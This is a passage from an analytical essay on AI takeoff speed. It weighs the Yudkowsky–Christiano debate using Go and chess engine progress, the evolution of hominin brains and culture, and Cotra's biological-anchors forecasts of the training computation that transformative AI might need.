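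The highest ratings are the least certain. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. No comparable match calibrates the ratings above AlphaGo Lee's, since Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

The deduction for hardware is also a guess. In DeepMind's tests, the original AlphaGo reached an Elo rating of 2890 with eight graphics processors but only 2181 with one, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. But later versions got much stronger while using less hardware to play. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) show power consumption falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a small fraction of that, and they credit the change of algorithm for most of the gain in strength and efficiency. Christiano's two-year deduction covers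 only the hardware used during play, not the much larger amount DeepMind used for training.

Even the old rate is uncertain. If programs were improving by a full stone, or 230 points, a year, the estimate of 16 years of progress falls to 14. But the best programs climbed only from 5 dan to 6 dan on KGS between 2011 and 2015, and at that slower rate the jump would equal more years of progress. Ten years is a fair central estimate, give or take several years.

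Part of the jump took Go programs past the best humans, and Christiano at first thought this part had come only slightly early. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, whose ratings would then be a little below 3,700. At 200 points a year, Crazy Stone's successors would have reached that level in about 2023 or 2024. Christiano had complained that DeepMind made too much of a bad forecast that a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The forecast was too pessimistic for a professional of Fan Hui's strength, for whom the trend implied about five years, but for a player like Lee Sedol the trend implied eight or nine, which is not far from a decade. Christiano later conceded that he had understated this part of the gap.

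### Hindsight, neglect and investment

Yudkowsky's worry about stones was part of a broader complaint that someone who already knows what happened can try out measures until one makes it look predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like if people had measured it in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. That is a good defence of the graph, but the broader complaint still has merit. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to better than AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, and its rating rose smoothly when plotted against hours of training. A forecaster in 2015 had only the plot against calendar years, on which progress over the next two years was extraordinary.

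In his main reply, Christiano accepted the jump and tried to explain it. Very few people had worked on Go programs, and then DeepMind put far more engineering into one than anybody had before. He expects fast local progress mostly in areas that have received little attention, because where many people are already trying hard to improve something, they will have found most of the easy gains.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that their disagreement was about whether advanced AI will resemble an innovation or an industry. An innovation is something that works for the first time. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew after earlier machines had failed, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why this should have been predictable from a steady trend in transport. An industry's performance is the sum of many people's small improvements, so one clever idea seldom changes it much. Christiano thinks innovations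 usually start as poor prototypes with little effect on the world, then attract investment and become industries by the time they matter. The first flight was sudden, but it did not suddenly change the cost of travelling a mile. He thinks deep learning is well into its industrial phase.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the history of ships and bridges has no bearing on whether a far better algorithm is within reach, which is simply a fact about the world. Shulman replied that such large jumps have been rare, in computer science as elsewhere, so a huge algorithmic leap just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a second, separate coincidence. His argument makes a leap less likely but doesn't rule one out. Christiano's explanation has a different weakness, because people can blame neglect for any jump after the fact. Testing it properly would require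 the same innovation to enter a field where people had already invested heavily.

### Neural evaluation in chess

Chess comes close to providing that test. The day before their argument about Go, Christiano had asked Yudkowsky whether neural evaluation would produce a noticeable jump in the graph of chess engine strength. Yudkowsky guessed that the graph would jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs. He did not hold this view strongly, and noted that DeepMind had aimed more for generality than for raw strength.

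AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish's developers estimate that their engine gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, so the lead equalled about 15 months of development. AlphaZero played the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 engine championship, so ordinary development would have closed most of the gap by the time DeepMind announced the result.

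Stockfish adopted a neural network of its own in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small network, first developed for shogi, that learns from the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions and runs efficiently on ordinary processors. It replaced the expert-written formula for scoring positions but left the search in place. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the change roughly halved the number of positions the engine could search per second but still made it at least 80 Elo points stronger. Stockfish 12 gained 130 points over the previous release (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*), which Stockfish's developers attribute to the network and the tuning that went with it.

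Stockfish's gain of 80 points a year includes those 130 points. Without them it would have gained about 54 a year, so the network was worth roughly two and a half years of progress. A higher estimate comes from the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, which lists the old formula as about 250 points weaker when the developers deleted it in 2023, equivalent to three to five years of progress. But by then they had spent three years improving the networks instead of the formula. The Swedish rating list shows no break in the trend, with the top rating rising by 52 points a year from 2016 to 2020. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a tournament report from the time, describes the network as a radical change to the engine's architecture, but its effect on playing strength was much less radical.

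Closely related methods therefore put Go about ten years ahead of trend and chess one to three years ahead. Christiano's account predicts this difference, which counts against Yudkowsky's tentative guess. But the games differed in more than investment. Strong chess engines often draw with each other, which hides some of any improvement. Chess programmers also already had a workable evaluation function, while Go programmers had none until neural networks supplied one. Shogi falls between the two games, since draws are rare but expert-written evaluation worked reasonably well. AlphaZero scored 91% against the champion shogi program Elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Shogi also had fewer developers than chess, so either lower investment or the nature of the game could explain the result.

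### What each view implies for AI now

If Christiano is right, language models today are more like chess engines in 2020 than Go programs in 2015. So much money has already gone into them that a new training method should bring a year or two of extra progress, not ten. Large jumps would show up on tasks that nobody had trained for until recently, and the overall trends would give useful warning. He allowed for one dangerous exception, in which AI's ability to improve AI grows the way AlphaZero's ability to play Go did, and progress becomes extremely fast. He could imagine that happening if investment in this ability grew from the work of a few individuals to billions of dollars within a few years.

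If Yudkowsky is right, current AI may still lack something as important as position evaluation was in Go, and we can't tell from existing charts when somebody will find it. How fast AI improves after that discovery would matter as much as when it happens. Lee Sedol could still win a game against AlphaGo in March 2016, but ten months later the best professionals lost sixty in a row to it. Anyone planning to learn how to supervise such systems while humans could still compete with them would have had less than a year.

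The smooth benchmark results since 2021 are weaker evidence on this question than they may seem. Yudkowsky said at the time that he too expects trends measured by benchmarks to continue, partly because developers aim at benchmarks. He was generally reluctant to bet against measured trends, although the two later agreed on a bet about mathematics. His prediction concerns a system whose most important abilities no one yet measures.

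## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about sudden gains

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a gain that no earlier chart predicted is the human species. The argument has four parts:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is only a few hundred thousand generations.
2. The two species' brains still share a plan. The human brain is about three times as large, but it has no major part that a chimpanzee's brain lacks.
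3. The difference in technological power is enormous. Humans have landed on the Moon, and no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way there.
4. A fairly small change to a mind can therefore bring a huge gain in what it can do, and AI developers may come across such a change too.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the same history to ask whether each improvement in the minds of hominins (the human branch since the split from chimpanzees) took longer to evolve than the one before. If so, AI developers might also expect diminishing returns. He saw no sign of such a slowdown in the fossils and gave two further reasons to doubt it.

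The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so better-designed brains must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

The other reason comes from the mathematics of selection. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s probability of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. An advantage a hundred times smaller gives 0.06% and 87,500 generations. If returns had fallen that steeply, human brains would have almost stopped evolving. Both reasons, however, concern fitness rather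 than problem-solving ability. Yudkowsky grants that if people chose mates partly for cleverness, a slight mental advantage could have brought far more offspring than its practical value would explain.

In 2013, Yudkowsky inferred from the steady returns in hominin evolution that AI progress would accelerate. Natural selection improved hominin minds from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning as it went. This supports fast recursive self-improvement without requiring a jump at any particular point. In his 2021 argument with Christiano, he made the stronger claim that some small changes must add many abilities at once, because brains that selection had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also do nuclear engineering. Steady growth in the evolutionary record would be enough to support the 2013 conclusion, but the 2021 one requires an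 abrupt change somewhere in that record.

### Brain volumes and neuron counts

| Hominin | Period | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | about 7 million years ago | about 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | about 3 million years ago | about 450 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | last 300,000 years | 1,350–1,500 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | overlapped with Neanderthals | 465–610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | about 430 ml |

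*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a fourfold increase in brain volume over seven million years, from about 350 ml to an average of 1,499 ml in the late Paleolithic. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Australopithecus* had a brain about the size of a great ape's. Yudkowsky's estimate that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzees' is a little high.

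Most of the growth in brain size came late in human evolution. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examined 193 fossils and found that cranial volumes stayed below or only slightly above 500 ml until about two million years ago. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) drew on fourteen earlier studies and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little for about a million years before each period.

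Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the rate biologists measure in living populations. Since a standard deviation is about 10% of brain size, brains would have doubled in fewer than 50 generations if every change had been an increase. Most changes must therefore have cancelled out. Selection could probably have enlarged the brain much faster if larger brains had consistently meant more surviving children.

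Specialists disagree about how gradual the growth was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports so many long pauses that they cast doubt on steady growth within species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the complete hominin fossil record and concluded that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in the more recent ones. On either account, the periods of growth lasted hundreds of thousands of years, so brain size did not rise as abruptly as technology did. Average brain size has even fallen since the late Paleolithic, while people invented farming, writing and spacecraft.

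Volume is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts them by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei. With M for a brain's mass and N for its number of neurons, her group found approximately

rodents: M ∝ N^1.6

primates: M ∝ N^1.1

Tripling the number of neurons makes a rodent's brain 5.8 times as heavy, but a primate's only 3.3 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, a large rodent. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) extended the counts to hoofed mammals and reported that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons varies between groups of mammals, while the relationship for other brain cells has stayed much the same for about 95 million years.

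According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected share of those neurons is in the cortex. It stands out among primates only in its total number of neurons, about 86 billion. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review, says this is about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans and suggests that human cognitive abilities might simply reflect the larger count. If so, the neurons that matter are probably those in the cortex. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans in total, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, and the human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant cortex.

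These counts support the claim that humans and apes share a brain plan, but they don't show whether humans are smarter because they have more neurons or because of how the neurons are connected. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in better algorithms, since organs can change size quickly and a fourfold enlargement should have taken much less time than it did. Size alone doesn't easily explain *Homo floresiensis*, which made sophisticated tools with a brain no bigger than an ape's, though it may have inherited much of its ability from ancestors with larger brains.

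### Christiano on what selection rewarded

Christiano replies that natural selection was not rewarding technology, whereas AI developers reward usefulness throughout development and should see it rise smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes two reasons Christiano gives for this difference. Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on their knowledge, even if their group gains a great deal. Christiano once suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow's, but designed for science, might be much better at science than humans are.

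Yudkowsky called this reply an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason AI might develop differently without showing how improvements in a mind relate to improvements in what it can do. Evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering, but they can do it. If a small change to an ape's brain adds that many abilities, that change is possible regardless of what selection rewarded, and developers might find it only after years of building shallower systems.

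Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's reply gives no independent reason to expect gradual progress. It only removes human evolution as evidence for a jump, so the case for gradual progress depends on the record of other technologies. But AI already differs from evolution in that companies pay for models much less capable than a human expert, whereas a chimpanzee is worth almost nothing to an employer. This fits Christiano's claim that selecting for usefulness produces useful intermediate stages, though a later jump is still possible.

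### Ngo's test of the reply

Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes that evolution didn't produce would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two were independent, the probability that both are true would be only 15%. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the reasoning was speculative and left out many considerations.

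To assess the first claim, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching.

Ngo gave 45% to the explanation that selection did not directly favour these skills. A speaker needs a listener, the listener needs some protection against lies, and a teacher may get nothing in return. This explanation best fits Christiano's reply. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and many species have overcome them, often by starting with help between relatives.

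Another 40% went to the possibility that cultural skills are not much use until an animal is clever or sociable enough. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability p, and a single failure ends the chain, the average number of individuals who hold the technique is 1/(1 − p). That is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Gradual improvements in copying can therefore produce much faster improvements in how long techniques survive. If this explanation is right, the sudden gain came from how culture works, and a similar gain could occur in AI regardless of what developers select for.

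The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities. If so, developers might be unable to add some important skill for a long time, then find it easy once their models had the prerequisites.

Ngo was more sceptical about the second claim. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers now choose the training process, but that process sets the details of the network, which developers understand poorly. They may also train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills emerge as a by-product, much as they did in evolution. If a new idea helps more when computing power is plentiful, discovering it late will cause a bigger jump than discovering it early.

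Some of this overstates how closely developers resemble evolution. A company that measures usefulness will keep an improvement even if it came about by accident. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at teaching might have had no more offspring than its neighbours, in which case selection would not have favoured the trait. Ngo also grants that people can fill the gaps in an AI's skills, which they don't do for wild animals, so an AI can be valuable while it is still bad at parts of a job. The 30% is hard to interpret because one overlooked idea would make the claim false, even if that idea had little effect on the pace of progress.

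### Culture as the cause

Many people credit the human gain to accumulated knowledge rather than individual brains, and the dates support this view. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, with brains no larger than before. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman adds that technology seems to have advanced faster where more people were in contact with one another, and fastest in Eurasia, while Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. The Tasmanians' brains were presumably no worse than anyone else's, but a skill that only a few people know can be lost when they die.

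If culture explains the gain, a forecaster might conclude that AI can't repeat it, since language models already learn from much of what humanity has written. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013 under the heading of one-time gains. A species can learn to accumulate knowledge only once, and AI would start already past that point.

His answer was that brains and culture depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans are most of the way across the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas an AI could copy itself thousands of times and share exact copies of what it learned. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to explain if crossing the threshold delivered most of the benefit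 at once. These are good reasons to expect better communication to bring further gains, but they do not establish how large or sudden those gains would be. Yudkowsky himself says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the cultural explanation quantitative. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope's calculation compares learning within a lifetime with learning by natural selection:

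1. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one.
2. In most animals, death erases nearly everything the individual learned.
3. If human culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of it, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up once what people learned was no longer all lost when they died. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Guided by scaling laws, developers use most of their computation for one large training run rather than for millions of small models that they then delete. They start each new model from scratch, but reusing the old computation would gain them little. If every model takes ten times as much computation as the last, all the earlier ones together took only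 a ninth as much as the newest. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible if AI contributes heavily to AI research or collects its own training data, but expects it to be less abrupt than the human case.

The argument's weak point is its claim that passing on knowledge was enough. By the same arithmetic, an animal that passed on only a millionth of what it learned would have a culture advancing about a thousand times faster than its genes. Capuchin monkeys do copy one another's tricks, such as smashing clams open with a rock. Yet Shulman says the technology of other primates has been stagnant for hundreds of thousands of years, because they don't actively teach one another and easily lose what they have discovered.

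Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Science requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. Byrnes argues that Pope deals only with sharing, and that an AI that could do all three would be a much bigger change than one that had merely read everything. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. The models available when Byrnes wrote were more like the animals in Pope's argument than the humans, because they could build on their own conclusions only within a single session or when developers trained them again.

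Byrnes also mentioned that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. It has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, but a proof-checking program can select the correct results in that field, and no such program exists for law or military strategy. A comparison with chimpanzees cannot show how much AI can still gain from better judgement in those two fields.

### Shulman's account of primate evolution

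Shulman starts from Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In the interview with Patel, he compares a larger brain to a larger AI model and a longer childhood to a longer training run. Humans have larger brains and longer childhoods than chimpanzees do. If a larger brain and more learning produce greater ability, we need to explain why other animals did not evolve them.

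Early death is a large part of his answer. Suppose half of a small animal's young die every three months. Half would survive a three-month childhood, but only 1 in 1,024 would survive a 30-month one. The longer childhood would give each survivor ten times as much learning but leave about one five-hundredth as many survivors. The economist Arthur Robson makes a similar argument about humans in a passage quoted by Econlib. He argues that if our ancestors had died at the rate chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherers could never have recovered the resources they put into raising children.

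The benefits of learning also depend on how an animal lives. A whale has a large brain but no hands, so it cannot turn a clever idea into a tool. Social animals tend to have larger brains, but in most species the benefits of a larger brain seem to have run out well before language. Human ancestors were large, long-lived animals with hands and companions worth copying. Fire made food easier to digest, which helped supply energy for a bigger brain. As the group's knowledge grew, each child had more to learn, so a larger brain and a longer childhood became more valuable. That led to more knowledge, so the process reinforced itself.

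This account also explains why brains did not keep growing. Shulman and Grace both estimate that doubling the size of the human brain would add about two standard deviations of cognitive ability. It would also raise the brain's share of the body's energy use from 20% to about 40%. During a famine, or where infectious disease was common, that extra energy use could determine who survived. Natural selection also has to remove harmful mutations in every generation, and it most quickly removes those that do the most damage to survival. When malaria kills more people than low cognitive ability does, selection acts more strongly on malaria resistance than on cognitive ability.

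On Shulman's reading, ability may have risen smoothly with brain size and learning, while the value of that ability to a hominin changed. The ordinary rate of change between generations fits this reading. So do the long pauses in Gingerich's series, since brain size would stay level whenever the disadvantages of a larger brain balanced its benefits. The reading also answers Yudkowsky's objection that simple enlargement should not have taken millions of years, because the disadvantages of larger brains, rather than the difficulty of evolving them, could have held back growth.

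The account implies that AI developers can keep increasing their models' abilities where evolution could not. The cost of training rises roughly in proportion to the computation used, and a model, unlike an animal, does not risk being killed by a predator before it finishes learning. Shulman calculates that, under the scaling laws for language models, a brain of human size should have millions of years of education. Animals therefore learn very efficiently, but from far less experience than would be ideal for brains of their size.

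The evidence for the central claim is weaker than the neat account suggests. Shulman puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among living people at 0.25 to 0.3, which leaves more than 90% of the variation to other causes. He also points out that humans differ from other primates in how much they play, imitate and teach. These are changes in motivation, which a model of brain size and training time leaves out. He regards them as ways of devoting more effort to learning, but a critic could equally side with Yudkowsky and call them small design changes with very large effects.

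Smooth gains in individual ability can also cause abrupt changes in a group. Shulman describes the decisive change as the point when hominins began to accumulate techniques faster than they lost them. Suppose a group loses 10% of its techniques each generation and invents new ones equal to 8% of its stock. After 100 generations, it will have about 13% of the techniques it started with. If a slight improvement in learning raises the rate of invention to 12%, it will instead have about seven times as many as it started with. A small difference between individuals can therefore determine whether a group's stock of techniques shrinks or grows exponentially. Smooth returns to scale likewise don't guarantee a smooth takeoff if AI systems begin to build on their own work.

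### One case

Technological civilisation has arisen only once, which limits how far the human case can move a forecaster. Christiano stated this limit in Bayesian terms. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether intelligence is unusually prone to sudden gains, and thinks that if it is not, there was still a 50% chance that human technology would appear suddenly because selection was not rewarding it. The human case can then at most double the odds, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If that chance was only 10%, the probability could rise to 91%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely Christiano's explanation was to begin with, which cannot be determined from one observation.

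Forecasters also chose this case because it ended in an enormous gain. Brains grew in elephants, whales, crows and several extinct hominins, but none of them built spacecraft. Someone who picked a case of brain growth at random would probably conclude that it has modest effects on the world. The human case shows that an enormous gain is possible, but not how often mental changes of that size produce one.

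A further selection effect arises because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes much longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one, so their times are almost no evidence of which lock was harder. Likewise, the time evolution took over a very improbable step is almost no evidence of how improbable the step was. But successful lockpickers open the hard locks at times spread over the whole five hours, whereas the step from apes to humans took only a few million years, a tiny part of Earth's history. That step was therefore probably not one of the very improbable ones, and the selection effect mainly undermines conclusions about how hard it was to evolve an ape.

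More cases would help, but the closest relatives of modern humans don't provide an independent one. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, long before modern humans began to farm or write.

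## Using brains and evolution to estimate the computing power needed

Human evolution gives forecasters only one case of a jump, but they can also use biology to estimate how much computing power AI might need. A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation used by a brain, a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. Forecasters compare it with the computation that AI developers will be able to afford.

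The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Extending the trend in computer speeds, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that figure by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long attack on such forecasts, dates the hardware milestone to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator had passed that speed by 2002.

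Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations per second covers running a brain but not training one. At that speed, GPT-3's training would have taken about 300 years. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec could hardly have foreseen this, because most AI programs of the 1980s had no separate training phase. A chess programmer, for example, wrote the search and ran it. At the opposite extreme, a later estimate of the total computation done by every brain that existed before modern humans came to roughly 10^43 operations.

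Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy covers the range between these extremes. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took that to mean economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the particular numbers were still "very much in flux".

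### Six anchors

The brain has about 10^15 synapses. If each one passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as about one arithmetic operation, a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. This estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, who gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra multiplied it by ten, to 10^16 FLOP per second, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. A Japanese supercomputer could do ten times that in 2020, so the obstacle was training.

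Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, gives the cost of training a brain-sized model as roughly

training FLOP = 10^30 × H

H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience, in seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be one second for a slot machine player and ten years for someone starting a company. The 10^30 comes from multiplying the 10^16 FLOP needed for each second of experience by about 10^14 training examples, a number Cotra took from scaling laws. Nobody knew the right H for a transformative model, so she used three ranges of H, each a thousand times longer than the last.

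| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long H | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
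| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, but the three horizons total 65% in both sources. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Alexander's figures for the three horizons are 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which match the formula's results at the bottom of each range.

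The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 needed. Cotra thought this was much too low and raised her median to 10^28. She was right to raise it, since Google's PaLM model used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 without having a transformative effect. The raw figure also omits evolution's role in shaping the brain that children start with.

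To estimate the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied three rough numbers: 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, 10^20 animals alive at any moment, and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal. The product is 10^41 FLOP. The 10^5 figure is for a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that all other animals hardly affect the total.

The genome anchor is the strangest of the six. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains rather than through all possible brains, so developers could perhaps train a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Alexander objects that much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

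### From a requirement to a year

The requirements assume the methods of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends that would make them affordable:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it hits 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

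Take the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, and let algorithms halve the requirement every two years.

1. In 2020 the training run needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, it would cost $3 × 10^17, or 300 quadrillion dollars.
2. By 2025 better algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of 5.7, and the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 4. The run now costs $1.3 × 10^16. The developer has $10^9, which is too little by a factor of 13 million.
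3. From then on, the cost falls by a factor of 1.87 each year and the budget grows by a factor of 1.41, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.
4. Closing it takes ln(13,000,000) / ln(2.64) ≈ 17 years, which gives 2042.

By then, the developer would be spending about $360 billion on one training run, just under Cotra's ceiling. The example and the variations below leave out her limit on algorithmic gains.

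| Change to the example | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| Price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | 2044 |
| Requirement 1,000 times smaller | 2035 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2032 |

A thousandfold error in the biological estimates moves the forecast date by seven years, but changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 1.4-fold to threefold a year moves it by ten. The large uncertainty about nematodes and genomes therefore matters less than it seems to, and less than the assumptions about growth.

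Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains also matters. For this anchor, she allowed at most a thousandfold improvement on 2020. With that limit, the original example and the version with threefold progress both give 2043, because algorithmic progress reaches the limit before anyone can afford the training run. Raising the rate in Cotra's model without raising the limit would therefore have made almost no difference for this anchor.

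Cotra combined all six anchors, with a wide spread around each, and found a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, Alexander tested this result by changing several inputs at once. He used different weights, faster algorithmic progress, a slower fall in prices, a spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP and slower economic growth. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. But some of them bring the date forward while others push it back, so we can't tell from this test how far a single wrong rate would move it.

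### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks the method fails whichever biological quantity the forecaster picks. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is worthless. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either turns computation into thought.

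On his account, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Only the available hardware has been graphed. The amount needed must fall as knowledge grows, so the available hardware will be enough at some point, but an estimate of the brain's computing power does not establish how much is needed now.

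Cotra tried to draw that line by estimating a rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky tested this rate against the past. If the computation required halves every two to three years, methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the computation should have been able to match anything AI could do in 2021. He finds this absurd. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks more than a few layers deep, and making a network bigger mostly didn't help. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to get better predictions by using that much computation in one model.

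This is a strong objection to using a single rate across a change of method, because no amount of extra computation would have been enough before the change. It is weaker when developers keep scaling up the same basic method.

Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast, which she rounded to 2050, was exactly thirty years away when she made it.

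Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the estimate is more useful as a bound than as a prediction. If training a huge network by brute force would eventually work, then once somebody can afford to do it, somebody will probably build transformative AI, either that way or by a cheaper route. The new method that Yudkowsky emphasises as a possibility would make AI arrive earlier than the estimate, which is a reason to treat the estimate as a soft upper limit. Karnofsky quotes passages in which Cotra had said much the same.

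He also responds to the comparison with watts, saying he would take a forecast from power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and were now approaching the brain's level, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation roughly meets those conditions and power does not. That is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts, although it relies on a loose match between AI systems and animals. Cotra had judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive, but Alexander reasonably asked what they were supposed to be impressive at.

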